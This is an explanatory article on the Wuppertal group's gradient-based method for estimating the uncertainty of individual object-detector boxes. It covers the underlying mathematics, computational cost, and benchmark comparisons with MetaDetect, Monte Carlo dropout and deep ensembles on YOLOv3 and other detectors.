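# Hanno Gottschalk and colleagues on gradient-based uncertainty for object detectors

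## Why a detector's score is not enough, and who worked on the problem

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of rectangles, called boxes. Each box has a class, such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a score between 0 and 1, which is the detector's estimate of how likely the box is to contain an object. In an automated car, the software that plans the route around other road users receives only the boxes whose score is above a cut-off, but the score is often unreliable for individual boxes.

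In January 2023, a group at the University of Wuppertal in Germany presented a further signal at the computer vision conference WACV. In *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors*, Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues treated the detector's prediction as the correct label and measured how strongly training on it would change the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. A strong change is a reason to doubt the predicted box. Hanno Gottschalk is the last of the paper's four authors.

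### From raw boxes to a final list

YOLOv3, one of the detectors the Wuppertal group used, lays three grids over a street photograph scaled to 608 by 608 pixels. The grids have 19, 38 and 76 cells to a side, and the detector puts out three boxes for every cell. Riedlinger (2023), in *Methods and Applications of Uncertainty Quantification for Object Recognition*, gives the total as 22,743 boxes. RetinaNet, another common detector, puts out about 100,000. Most of these boxes lie on road, sky and house fronts.

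Each raw box consists of four numbers for its position and size, one score, and one probability for each class the network has learned. COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, has 80 classes, so YOLOv3 trained on it produces 85 numbers per box, or nearly two million per image. The class with the highest probability becomes the predicted class.

The word "score" means slightly different things in different networks. YOLOv3 has a separate output for it, trained to be high on objects and low on background. For Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and Cascade R-CNN, the *Supplementary Material to Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* takes the highest class probability as the score. "Confidence" is broader and means any estimate of the probability that a detection is correct, whether or not it comes from the score.

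Two filters cut the raw boxes down. The first is the score threshold: every box that scores below some fixed value, say 0.3, goes. What remains tends to sit in clumps, because several neighbouring boxes fit the same pedestrian. Thinning out the clumps takes a measure of overlap, and the usual one is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

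Suppose two boxes lie on the same car, each 14 units wide and 10 high, with one shifted 3 units sideways and 1 unit up from the other. They share an 11 by 9 region, or 99 square units, and together they cover 140 + 140 − 99 = 181. Their IoU is the shared area divided by the total area covered, 99/181, or about 0.55. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

The second filter, non-maximum suppression, works from the top of the ranking down:

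1. Sort the remaining boxes by score.
2. Move the highest-scoring box to the final list.
3. Delete that box's candidate boxes from the ranking.
4. Repeat with whatever is left, until nothing is.

A candidate box for a given prediction is a raw output box that has the same predicted class, overlaps the prediction enough (the Wuppertal group required an IoU of at least 0.5) and scores above a small threshold. If four boxes on one pedestrian overlap heavily and score 0.92, 0.88, 0.71 and 0.55, the detector keeps the first and discards the other three. The discarded boxes still hold information about the object, and both the gradient method and its main rival use them.

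The score therefore determines both which boxes are considered and which box represents each group of overlapping boxes. The procedure discards the box that scored 0.88 even if it fits the pedestrian better than the one that scored 0.92. When two people walk so close together that their boxes overlap by half or more, the procedure treats them as one person.

### When a box counts as right

Researchers judge the final list by comparing it with hand-drawn boxes, known as the ground truth. A predicted box is a true positive if its IoU with a hand-drawn box of the same class is above a threshold, typically 0.5, and a false positive otherwise. A hand-drawn box that no prediction matches is a false negative.

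The rule is stricter than it sounds. The two boxes in the example above only just pass. If the second box moves 4 units sideways and 2 up, the shared area falls to 80, the total rises to 200, and the IoU drops to 0.4. The box still plainly marks the car, but it now counts as a false positive. The car also counts as missed unless another prediction matches it.

A detector can also give a high score to an object it has misclassified. Riedlinger shows a photograph in which YOLOv3 placed a box almost correctly around a cat but classified it as a "bird", with a score of 0.889. That score is reasonable as the probability that the box contains some object, but it is a poor guide to whether the detection is correct. YOLOv3's score was not designed for that purpose, since it does not cover the choice of class.

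Object detectors are evaluated using counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives, because true negatives cannot be counted in a meaningful way. A spam classifier's correct decisions on emails that are not spam can be counted, but when a detector correctly draws no box on an empty stretch of road, there is no natural number of boxes it could have drawn and did not.

Those counts also depend on the accuracy of the hand-drawn boxes. In street images from KITTI, a driving dataset recorded in Germany, Schubert, Kahl and Rottmann (2020, *MetaDetect*) found predictions with an IoU of exactly 0 that enclosed real objects of the right class that the annotators had missed. Some "false positives" are therefore errors in the labels, and these will affect the results more as detectors make fewer mistakes.

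### Why no threshold solves the problem

The 2023 paper opens with a street scene in which boxes with high scores sit accurately on their objects. Among boxes scoring below 0.3, some mark real objects and others mark nothing, and the score is not enough to distinguish them. With a threshold of 0.3, the detector misses these real objects, but lowering the threshold far enough to recover them also lets in false detections.

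The authors chose this image to make their case, so it doesn't show how common the situation is. Schubert and colleagues ran YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on three datasets and counted true and false positives over a range of score thresholds (33 for every combination except Faster R-CNN on KITTI). Both counts rose as the threshold fell. Neither could drop, since a lower threshold can only add boxes, but the rise in both shows that correct detections continue to appear among the wrong ones at low scores.

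Faster R-CNN on KITTI gave "person" and "car" boxes scores so close to 0 or 1 that moving the score threshold between 0.1 and 0.8 made only a marginal difference. To see more of a change, Schubert and colleagues had to lower the threshold in steps from 0.1 to one trillionth. They suspected that the network had overfitted, meaning it had fitted its training images too closely. Even so, the case shows how little a score of 0.99 can mean when nearly every box the network accepts gets one.

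The score is still useful. With YOLOv3 on KITTI, Schubert and colleagues measured a high correlation, 0.82, between a box's score and its IoU with the real object. But the score still misjudges some boxes, and these errors matter on a road. A false positive can make the car brake for a pedestrian who is not there, and if that happens often enough, nobody can use the system. A false negative may be a pedestrian or cyclist the car does not react to. Riedlinger and colleagues consider false negatives perhaps the worse of the two errors. But a manufacturer cannot avoid them simply by lowering the score threshold towards zero, because false positives then multiply.

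Raising the threshold on a detector's score removes both phantoms and real pedestrians, and lowering it brings both back. For a fixed set of boxes in a fixed order, the threshold only selects a point on one trade-off curve between phantoms and missed people. Getting fewer phantoms without missing more people requires ranking real pedestrians higher and phantoms lower, which takes information the score does not contain. Calibration, which rescales scores to match the observed share of correct detections, does not improve the trade-off if it keeps the boxes in the same order. Schubert and colleagues raised the related objection that most calibration methods correct the score as a statistical average, which does not show whether a particular box is right.

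### Two reasons to doubt a box

Extra information about a detection is usually an estimate of uncertainty, which researchers divide into two kinds by source.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data. For example, when a distant cyclist at dusk is half hidden behind a parked van, the image does not show exactly where the bicycle ends, and two careful annotators would draw different boxes. More training data would not remove this uncertainty.

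Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or from the choice of model. A detector whose training images all show dry summer streets may fail on a pedestrian in a long winter coat under an umbrella, even in a sharp, well-lit picture. Adding enough rainy streets to the training set would reduce this uncertainty. Riedlinger's dissertation also counts uncertainty as epistemic when the network is too simple for the task or when training stopped short of the best weights the network could have reached.

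In practice, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can occur together. The cyclist at dusk is hard to make out, and may also be of a type that is rare in the training data. The common summary measures do not separate the two sources. As Riedlinger points out, the spread of a network's predicted probabilities reflects both, and it is hard to isolate the aleatoric part without knowing how large the epistemic part is. The gradient papers focus on epistemic uncertainty, as their title indicates. This is the more useful target for a safety engineer, who can reduce epistemic uncertainty, for instance by collecting the missing images.

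The extreme case is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the data on which the network was trained. Riedlinger's example is a giraffe in a European street. He uses it for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. A network with no class for giraffes must assign those pixels to one of its existing classes, and it often does so with high confidence. A detector can instead draw no box. Because it was trained to ignore everything outside its list of classes, ignoring the giraffe is not obviously a mistake by the detector's own rules, although it is certainly a problem for the car. Riedlinger and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no widely accepted definition of out-of-distribution for detectors, and they left tests on such data to later work.

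### Who did what

The gradient idea began with image classifiers, for which uncertainty is a simpler notion because they give one answer per picture. In *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*, Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018) trained small networks on handwritten digits, then fed them letters, shrunken photographs and random noise, none of which has a correct answer between 0 and 9. For each input, they took the predicted digit as the label and computed how much the network would have to relearn if that prediction were true. They called this quantity "re-learning-stress" and used it as a measure of uncertainty. Philipp Oberdiek was at the Technical University of Dortmund, and Matthias Rottmann and Gottschalk were at Wuppertal.

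Extending this to detectors took three more years, largely because a detector makes many predictions per image, all of which depend on the same weights. Tobias Riedlinger, Rottmann, Marius Schubert and Gottschalk (2021) posted the first version as a preprint in July of that year. The later conference paper has the same title and lists the same authors in the same order. According to the foreword to his dissertation, Riedlinger carried out the work independently, except that Schubert implemented the MetaDetect method for the comparison. Gottschalk supervised the dissertation and Rottmann co-supervised it.

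MetaDetect, the main competing method based on the detector's output, is a separate line of work from the same university. Schubert, Karsten Kahl and Rottmann wrote it, and they thank Gottschalk in the acknowledgements for discussion and advice.

The same caution applies to "Uncertainty Quantification for Object Detection: Output- and Gradient-Based Approaches", a chapter by Riedlinger, Schubert, Kahl and Rottmann that compares the two approaches. It appeared in *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving*, an open-access book edited by Fingscheidt, Gottschalk and Houben (2022). Gottschalk co-wrote two other chapters of the book, but not this one. He thus contributed to the detector work as a co-originator of the underlying idea, a supervisor and a co-author, while Riedlinger did most of the work of making the idea run on detectors.

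The 2022 chapter and the 2023 paper both came out of KI-Absicherung (Safe AI for Automated Driving), a German research project funded by the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs. It had 24 partners from industry, universities and research institutes, and a project leader from Volkswagen. It aimed to build a safety argument for driving functions that rely on machine learning. A safety argument is a structured case that a function is safe enough to use, like those engineers already make for brakes and steering. The 2023 paper also lists money from the state of North Rhine-Westphalia and the European Fund for Regional Development, and computing time on the JUWELS supercomputer at Jülich. MetaDetect drew on the same European grant, but its acknowledgements do not mention KI-Absicherung.

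## How a training loss becomes an uncertainty measure for one box

An image classifier learns by comparing its output with a correct label, and the loss measures the mismatch. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct class. With p = 0.9 the loss is 0.11, and with p = 0.1 it is 2.3. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight in the network, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Training subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, so a longer gradient produces a larger correction.

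A network in use has no correct label to compare with. Oberdiek and colleagues put the predicted class ŷ in its place:

g(x) = ∇_w L(p(x, w), ŷ)

Here x is the image, w the weights, L the loss and p the list of class probabilities. The predicted class also depends on the weights, but the calculation treats it as fixed, like a real label. Riedlinger and colleagues call the result the self-learning gradient. It is generally not zero, because the label replaces the highest probability in the output with 1 and the others with 0. For example, an output of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) becomes the label (1, 0, 0), known as a one-hot label, and training on it would push 0.9 towards 1. The "re-learning-stress" of the 2018 paper is the size of that push.

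The idea worked about as well as simpler ones on handwritten digits. Oberdiek and colleagues trained ten small networks and tested each on 200,000 digits. They measured how often a randomly chosen correct prediction was scored as less uncertain than a randomly chosen wrong one. This happened 97.78% of the time when the score was the length of the gradient and 97.82% when it was based on the highest class probability. The mathematics of the last layer largely explains why the two results are so close.

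### The last layer

The last layer of a classifier receives a list of numbers h, the features that earlier layers computed from the image. It multiplies them by a weight matrix W and converts the results into probabilities that sum to 1. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, worked out the gradient for this layer in order to choose which images people should label next. For the row of W that belongs to class i, it is

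∂L/∂W_i = (p_i − y_i) h

where y_i is 1 for the class used as the label and 0 for the others. Every entry of the gradient is thus one entry of the output error p − y times one feature. Squaring all the entries, adding them up and taking the root gives the 2-norm, the ordinary length of a vector, and the sum splits into two factors:

‖g‖ = ‖p − y‖ · ‖h‖

The table below works this out for three predictions with a feature norm ‖h‖ of 10. The last column gives the gradient that real training would produce if the second class were correct.

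| Class probabilities | Output error p − y | Self-learning gradient norm | True gradient norm if the second class is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 6.2 | 8.8 |
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05) | 1.2 | 13.1 |
| (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) | (−0.01, 0.005, 0.005) | 0.12 | 14.0 |

The third row shows a mistake that the self-learning gradient cannot reveal. If the network gives 99% to the wrong class, the true gradient is more than a hundred times as long as the self-learning gradient. Ash and colleagues proved that the predicted label always gives the shortest last-layer gradient of any label. They describe the length of that gradient as a conservative estimate of how much an image would change the model. This is a drawback for a safety check, because any error in the estimate makes it too low.

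The length of this gradient adds the feature norm to the information in the class probabilities. Two images with identical probabilities can therefore have different gradients if one activates the features more strongly. The gradients of deeper layers depend on more of the network, but they are not necessarily more useful. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (2022) found that the gradients of the last layer alone were more informative for detecting out-of-distribution images than those of the whole network.

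The factorisation also saves a lot of computation. *Pixel-wise Gradient Uncertainty for Convolutional Neural Networks applied to Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Maag and Riedlinger, 2023) uses it to score every pixel of a street scene, which would otherwise take about a million separate gradient calculations for a high-resolution image.

### One box as the label, and a mask

A detector's loss sums contributions from all its raw boxes. Using the full list of predictions as the label therefore gives one gradient for the whole image, with no way to tell which box caused it. Riedlinger and colleagues changed both the predictions and the label that the loss compares.

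The first change is to use a single predicted box as the only label. This creates a new problem when the image contains other objects. Suppose the detector gives the left of two pedestrians a score of 0.92 and the right one 0.95, and the left box serves as the label. The loss then treats the right box as background. In YOLOv3, the derivative of the score loss with respect to the raw score output is s − 1 for a box matched to the label and s for a background box, where s is the score. The left box contributes −0.08 and the right box 0.95. Nearly all of the gradient comes from the right box, and a training step would teach the network to stop detecting that pedestrian. The correct detection of the right pedestrian would therefore make the left box look uncertain.

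So the second change is a mask on the output. Only the predicted box and its candidate boxes enter the loss:

g_cand(x, ŷ_j) = ∇_w L(cand[ŷ_j](x, w), ŷ_j)

where ŷ_j is the chosen box and cand[ŷ_j] its set of candidates. The right pedestrian drops out of the calculation.

The localisation gradient is useful only if the predicted box is compared with other candidate boxes. If the box were compared only with itself, the label's position would be exactly the predicted position, so the gradient would be zero however badly the box fit. The class probabilities would still produce a gradient, because turning them into a one-hot label leaves a difference. When another candidate is 10% wider than the predicted box, YOLOv3's width term has a derivative of 2 · log(1.1), or about 0.19. The localisation gradient thus reflects how much the candidates differ in position and size.

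A YOLOv3 box with no other candidates therefore has a localisation gradient of zero, which on its own looks like perfect certainty. RetinaNet uses the absolute difference as its localisation loss, and the derivative of that loss has the same size whether a candidate is slightly or badly off.

### From a gradient to 36 numbers

YOLOv3's loss has separate terms for localisation, score and class. Riedlinger and colleagues took a gradient of each term for each of the last two layers only. YOLOv3 has three parallel output branches, one per grid, but each box comes from only one of them, so there are six gradients per box.

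Each gradient still has one entry per weight in its layer, which is far too many to use directly. Six summary statistics replace these entries: their minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, 1-norm (the sum of their absolute values) and 2-norm. With six gradients, this gives 36 features per box. The same method gives 24 for RetinaNet, 48 for Faster R-CNN and 96 for Cascade R-CNN, which refines its boxes in three stages.

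The norms measure length, and the minimum and maximum give the most extreme entries. The mean is harder to justify, because positive and negative entries cancel. The *Supplementary Material to Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* defends it by citing decent separation in the 2018 experiments. But Oberdiek and colleagues had judged the mean unsuitable for threshold tests and left it out of theirs. A model that combines many features can still benefit from it, and using all six summaries did help. On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 classes, a second model classified YOLOv3's detections as true or false. It ranked a true detection above a false one 94.76% of the time with the 2-norms alone, 95.03% with both norms and 95.80% with all six summaries.

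Adding gradients from more layers helped less. On KITTI, the same measure rose from 98.04% with the last layer to 98.19% with the last five. The gain was larger for predicting a box's IoU, where the share of variation explained rose from 84.4% to 86.2%.

### Does "epistemic" fit?

Riedlinger and colleagues support the word "epistemic" in their title with a condition for classifiers. Let M(x) be the size of the self-learning gradient for image x, and ε(x) the probability that the prediction on x is wrong. The gradient is larger on average for wrong predictions than for correct ones exactly when M(x) and ε(x) have a positive covariance, which means they tend to be high on the same images.

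The proof takes two lines. An image contributes to the average over errors in proportion to ε(x), and to the average over correct predictions in proportion to 1 − ε(x):

E[M | wrong] = E[ε(x) M(x)] / ε = E[M] + Cov(M, ε(x)) / ε

E[M | correct] = E[(1 − ε(x)) M(x)] / (1 − ε) = E[M] − Cov(M, ε(x)) / (1 − ε)

The first exceeds the second if and only if the covariance is positive. Riedlinger and colleagues cite earlier classifier experiments, including those from 2018, in which it was positive.

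The proof doesn't depend on M coming from a gradient. The statement holds for any number computed from an image, including its brightness, so it means only that a useful warning signal is one that tends to be high where errors are common, whatever the cause of those errors.

A perfect model of noisy data shows the difficulty. Suppose half the images are clear, with the more likely of two classes correct 99% of the time, and half are blurry, with the more likely class correct 60% of the time. A network that has learned these probabilities exactly has no epistemic uncertainty left, because more data would not improve it. With a feature norm of 10, its last-layer gradient has a norm of about 0.14 on clear images and 5.7 on blurry ones. The gradient norm averages 5.5 over wrong predictions and 2.2 over correct ones, so the condition holds comfortably even though all of the uncertainty is aleatoric.

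The supplement's argument for the epistemic reading is that an accurate model's self-learning gradient is close to the true one, so a positive covariance means that training takes larger steps where the model performs poorly. The model is still adapting there, and local improvement is possible because large enough networks can approximate almost any function. This is persuasive if the errors come from gaps in the training data. On the blurry images, though, no better function exists, and the steps stay large but cancel out on average because different labels produce opposing gradients. Maag and Riedlinger's version has the same problem. They start from an average gradient that vanishes at the end of training, then assume that the individual gradients on familiar data are small.

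Later work tried to derive the epistemic interpretation from stated assumptions. Wang and Ji (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*, assume unlimited training data around a familiar image, a sufficiently complex network and weights that are optimal in that neighbourhood. They argue that the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is then zero on familiar images, so a large gradient signals an unfamiliar one. *CUPID* (2026) gives a similar justification for using gradient norms.

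Wang and Ji admit that their assumptions are generally hard to meet. Noisy labels are another problem. The last layer normally adds an adjustable constant to each class's value, and the derivative of a class probability p with respect to its own constant is p(1 − p). This derivative is zero only when p is 0 or 1, so the conclusion cannot hold exactly on the blurry images, however much data the network was trained on.

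Their second, more modest result is an upper bound on how much the prediction shifts when the weights change by small random amounts. The bound is an average gradient norm, taken over all classes and weighted by their predicted probabilities, whereas the Wuppertal method uses only the predicted class. In the 99% example, averaging raises the last-layer value from 0.12 to only 0.26, so the blind spot remains.

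Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, give the clearest derivation. They treat the weights as uncertain and ask how much the predicted probability would vary across plausible values of the weights. If the probability changes roughly in a straight line as the weights change, its variance is

Var(p) ≈ gᵀ Σ g

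where g is now the gradient of the probability and Σ the covariance matrix of the weights. They then assume that Σ is isotropic, meaning that every weight is equally uncertain and independent of the others. Up to an unknown constant, the variance becomes ‖g‖². Noise gets a separate estimate, p(1 − p).

Their gradient is the gradient of the probability p, and the self-learning gradient is the gradient of −log p. By the chain rule, the lengths of the two gradients differ only by a factor of p, which hardly matters when p is near 1. For a classifier, the argument therefore applies almost unchanged to the 2-norm.

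With unlimited data, the uncertainty in the weights shrinks to zero, and the true epistemic uncertainty should shrink with it. The formula omits the unknown constant that would reflect this, so it still ranks blurry images above clear ones. Grünefeld and colleagues acknowledge that omitting the constant prevents absolute comparisons between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates, and comparisons between models.

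They checked the ranking against a much slower reference method that samples many plausible sets of weights. On small classification problems, the rank correlation ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. On a nonlinear regression problem, where the network predicts a quantity instead of a class, the ordinary correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.93 for a method that estimates Σ. Predicting box coordinates is also regression, so the assumption of equally uncertain weights may be weakest for the localisation gradients. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) starts from the version that keeps Σ, but describes the standard way of computing it as impractical for individual boxes.

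The self-learning gradient is better described as a measure of how strongly a prediction depends on the exact values of the weights. Both missing knowledge and noise can raise it. An engineer who collects more training images wherever the gradients are large will fill some gaps in the detector's knowledge, but will also collect blurry images whose ambiguity more data cannot resolve.

### What it costs to compute

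The main alternatives for estimating epistemic uncertainty run a network several times. Riedlinger and colleagues proved a theorem comparing the number of arithmetic operations each approach needs. Computing the last-layer gradient for one box requires searching the output grid for candidates, then doing a calculation whose size depends on the number of input and output channels but not on the size of the grid. Each extra sample of Monte Carlo dropout requires recomputing the last layer at every grid position, even when dropout is applied only just before that layer.

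For a 19 by 19 grid with 1,000 input channels, 255 output channels and filters that cover one position each, one box's gradient takes about 350,000 operations and one dropout sample about 92 million, ignoring constant factors. A sample serves every box in the image, but each box needs its own gradient. The gradient method's advantage therefore depends on having few boxes, and the group first discarded those with very low scores, which left around 150 per image.

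Gradients also can't be computed until the detector finishes its normal pass, whereas dropout samples can run in parallel. To measure the effect in practice, the group timed YOLOv3 on KITTI, one image at a time, on an Nvidia Quadro P6000 graphics card.

| Method | Frames per second | Milliseconds per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 43.48 | 23.0 |
| Gradients of the last layer | 34.77 | 28.8 |
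| Monte Carlo dropout, 30 samples | 31.45 | 31.8 |
| Deep ensemble, 5 networks | 9.17 | 109.1 |

Gradients add about 6 milliseconds per frame and dropout about 9. The ensemble's time is higher than necessary because its five networks ran one after another. The gradient time covers 18 features from one layer, while most of the accuracy results use 36 features from two layers. It also relies on hand-derived formulas that process the boxes in parallel. In some other experiments, the group used standard software to compute the gradients box by box, which is far less efficient according to the supplement. The timings leave out MetaDetect, which computes its features from boxes the detector has already produced, without gradients or repeated runs.

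## How gradients compare with uncertainty taken from the output

Computing gradients takes slightly less time than dropout, but that matters only if they distinguish right boxes from wrong ones well. Because 36 gradient summaries can't be compared directly with 30 dropout samples or a single score, the Wuppertal group gives each method's features to the same kind of small second model and measures how well that model predicts the quality of the detector's boxes.

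### The common test

The detector first processes images that were not in its training data. Each box left after non-maximum suppression becomes one row of a dataset, and the columns hold one method's features for that box. The hand-drawn boxes are used to label each row with the box's highest IoU with a real object and whether it counts as a true or a false positive. Using only the features, and not the image, a meta classifier learns to predict the probability that the detection is true, and a meta regression model learns to predict the IoU.

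In *Uncertainty Quantification for Object Detection* (the 2022 book chapter), Riedlinger, Schubert and colleagues split this data in half at random, trained the second model on one half and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves. They did this ten times. The second model uses gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. The "gradient" in its name is unrelated to the self-learning gradient. Schubert and colleagues had also tried linear models and small neural networks on the MetaDetect features, but gradient boosting did better on all three of their datasets.

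AuROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is one of three measures that summarise the results. It is the chance that the meta classifier gives a randomly chosen true detection a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives an AuROC of 50%.

Average precision penalizes false boxes near the top of the ranking more heavily than AuROC does. To compute it, one goes down the list from the highest probability, notes at each true box what share of the boxes so far are true, and averages those shares. Suppose a detector returns 100 true and 1,000 false boxes, roughly the proportion for YOLOv3 on Pascal VOC. If 50 false boxes rank above all the true ones and the other 950 below them, AuROC is 95% but average precision is only 45%. Researchers also use average precision to rate detectors, but here it rates the second model.

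For meta regression the measure is R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σ(u_i − û_i)² / Σ(u_i − ū)²

where u_i is the true IoU of box i, û_i the predicted IoU and ū the average over all boxes. A model that always guesses the average gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1.

R-squared values are comparable only if they come from the same boxes, because R-squared depends heavily on which boxes are included. With MetaDetect features for YOLOv3 on KITTI, Schubert and colleagues measured 44.9% for boxes scoring at least 0.5 and 77.7% for boxes scoring at least 0.1. The second value is probably higher because the lower threshold adds many boxes on empty background, and an IoU near zero is easy to predict.

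### The rivals

The methods that need the least computation use only the box's own output. The simplest is the score, a single number. Another is the entropy of the class probabilities, −Σ p_c log p_c, which is low when one class takes nearly all the probability and high when several classes share it. The energy score, −T log Σ exp(z_c/T), uses the raw class values z_c before the network turns them into probabilities. The group got its best results with T set to 100. Another method, "full softmax", passes all the class probabilities to the second model, which learns how to combine them.

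Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles need repeated runs. For dropout, the group drew 30 samples with a random half of the last layer's inputs switched off. For the ensemble, it trained five YOLOv3 networks from scratch. Both methods use the standard deviations of the box's coordinates, score and class probabilities across runs as features. More runs would have changed little. On KITTI, R-squared was 82.1% with either 30 or 40 dropout samples. It rose only from 84.2% to 84.9% when the ensemble grew from five networks to eight.

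MetaDetect uses the boxes that non-maximum suppression throws away. It has 46 features plus one per class, which makes 126 on COCO:

- the number of candidate boxes, counting the predicted box itself
- the predicted box's coordinates, score, class probabilities, area and perimeter
- its overlap with the second-best candidate
- the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation, over the candidates, of the coordinates, score, area, perimeter and overlap
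- five ratios of area to perimeter

A pedestrian with a dozen closely matching candidate boxes gets very different values from a shadow that triggered one stray box. On KITTI, the number of candidate boxes alone had a correlation of 0.71 with IoU.

### Results on YOLOv3

The percentages below come from the main comparison tables in the 2023 paper by Riedlinger and colleagues. "Gradients" means all six summaries of each gradient.

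| Features | VOC AuROC | VOC R² | COCO AuROC | COCO R² | KITTI AuROC | KITTI R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 90.68 | 48.29 | 82.97 | 32.60 | 96.53 | 78.86 |
| Full softmax | 93.81 | 53.86 | 82.91 | 36.95 | 97.07 | 78.92 |
| Dropout | 96.72 | 61.63 | 89.04 | 43.85 | 97.60 | 82.10 |
| Ensemble | 96.87 | 61.48 | 88.97 | 43.53 | 97.98 | 84.18 |
| MetaDetect | 95.78 | 60.36 | 87.16 | 44.22 | 98.23 | 85.88 |
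| Gradients | 95.80 | 62.50 | 88.07 | 44.90 | 98.04 | 85.40 |
| Dropout, ensemble and MetaDetect | 97.66 | 69.38 | 91.14 | 54.07 | 98.56 | 87.78 |
| The same with gradients | 97.95 | 72.26 | 91.65 | 56.14 | 98.74 | 88.80 |

Gradients beat the score everywhere in the table, but no method is best throughout. The sampling methods, dropout and the ensemble, have the best AuROC on VOC and COCO, gradients have the best R-squared there, and MetaDetect leads on KITTI. The gap is largest in average precision, which on COCO was 69.62% for gradients and 69.41% for MetaDetect, against 64.94% for dropout and 64.05% for the ensemble. The sampling methods therefore placed more false boxes near the top of their rankings, even though their AuROC was higher.

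Entropy and energy did worse than the plain score on COCO and KITTI. YOLOv3's loss trains the class probabilities only on boxes that match a real object, so the probability of "car" can be high even on empty road.

The results vary by only about 0.1 points when the group repeats the test with other random splits, but those repeats retrain only the second model, not the detector. The 2021 preprint by Riedlinger and colleagues has different COCO figures even for the plain score, which suggests a differently trained detector. In the preprint, gradients reached an R-squared of 48.0% on COCO, three points more than in the published version. The four stronger methods are within 1.4 points of each other in that column of the table, so their exact order means little. The comparison with dropout is more robust. In both versions, dropout had the better AuROC on VOC and COCO, and gradients were ahead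 in every other combination of measure and dataset.

### Other detectors

The group repeated the comparison with MetaDetect on Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and Cascade R-CNN. Gradients had higher AuROC and R-squared than MetaDetect in eight of the nine combinations of detector and dataset. The largest gap was for Faster R-CNN on VOC, where R-squared was 39.94% for the score, 47.92% for MetaDetect and 59.40% for gradients. A plausible reason is that Faster R-CNN proposes regions in one stage and classifies them in a second, and the gradient features cover layers from both stages, while MetaDetect uses only the final output.

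The exception was Cascade R-CNN on COCO, where AuROC was 94.11% for the score, 94.10% for MetaDetect and 93.97% for gradients. Cascade R-CNN was the strongest detector in the test, among the top ten on the official COCO leaderboard when the group wrote the paper, and its score was already hard to improve on. Its score was harder to improve on for the other datasets too. On VOC, gradients improved R-squared over the score by 6 points, compared with 19 for Faster R-CNN. The benefit for a very good detector is therefore likely to be smaller than the YOLOv3 results suggest.

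Gradients do less well on average precision. In the *Supplementary Material to Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors*, gradients alone fall below the score in four of the nine combinations, by as much as 2.2 points for Cascade R-CNN on COCO. MetaDetect falls below it in only one, but it has an advantage because its features include the score and the gradient model's do not. Gradients and MetaDetect together beat the score in all nine.

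Dropout did badly on two of these detectors. Its average precision for RetinaNet on VOC was 27.39%, against 66.30% for the score. According to the supplement, this was because the group matched samples by comparing the same raw output box across runs. Matching is a general problem for sampling methods. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) instead grouped nearby boxes from different runs in crowded 3D street scenes, and both dropout and ensembles still did worse than single-run methods. More runs did not help. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* also objects that the spread of the samples describes the uncertainty of their average, which is generally not the box the original detector produced.

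All four detectors in the Wuppertal tests are convolutional networks, whereas many newer detectors are transformers. *Model-Centric Diagnostics* (2026) found that transformer detectors with smaller gradients in their classification layers tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.90 across seven networks. That result compares whole networks, so it doesn't establish that gradients identify which of a single network's boxes are wrong.

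### What "orthogonal" means here

Adding gradients improves a model that already has dropout, ensemble and MetaDetect features. On VOC, R-squared rises from 69.38% to 72.26%, which removes about 9% of the variation that model left unexplained. Riedlinger and colleagues describe the information in gradients as "orthogonal" to that in output-based uncertainty. If the word means uncorrelated, as it usually does in statistics, this is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. It would also be surprising, since both kinds of feature depend on the same class probabilities, and the 2022 chapter itself cites earlier work in which gradient uncertainty correlated strongly with entropy.

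A gain of this kind depends on how well the other methods were set up. Schubert and colleagues added dropout features to MetaDetect and found no consistent improvement; on KITTI, R-squared rose from 77.66% to 77.80%. The preprint reports a large gain from the same kind of combination, from 58.99% to 65.52% on VOC. Schubert and colleagues used ten dropout runs instead of 30, left out the deviations of the class probabilities, and tested boxes with higher scores. They also noted that their dropout samples varied little.

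The supplement tested the box's own output, meaning its coordinates, score and class probabilities, as a feature set. It did slightly better than MetaDetect on all three datasets, although MetaDetect includes all of those numbers. The group attributes this to overfitting in the second model. If extra features can make the result worse, an improvement from adding gradients is more impressive. But the improvement could also come from gradients putting known information into a form that the second model's 30 small trees can use more easily.

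In the 2022 chapter, Riedlinger and colleagues looked for the most useful individual features by starting with the single best one, then repeatedly adding whichever improved the result most, up to nine. They chose from MetaDetect features, dropout features and 108 gradient features, which came from all three YOLOv3 branches for every box. On VOC, the dropout deviation of the score reached an AuROC of 91.7% by itself. Adding one gradient feature, the mean entry of a score gradient, raised this to 95.9%. Nine features reached 97.6%, the same as the full set.

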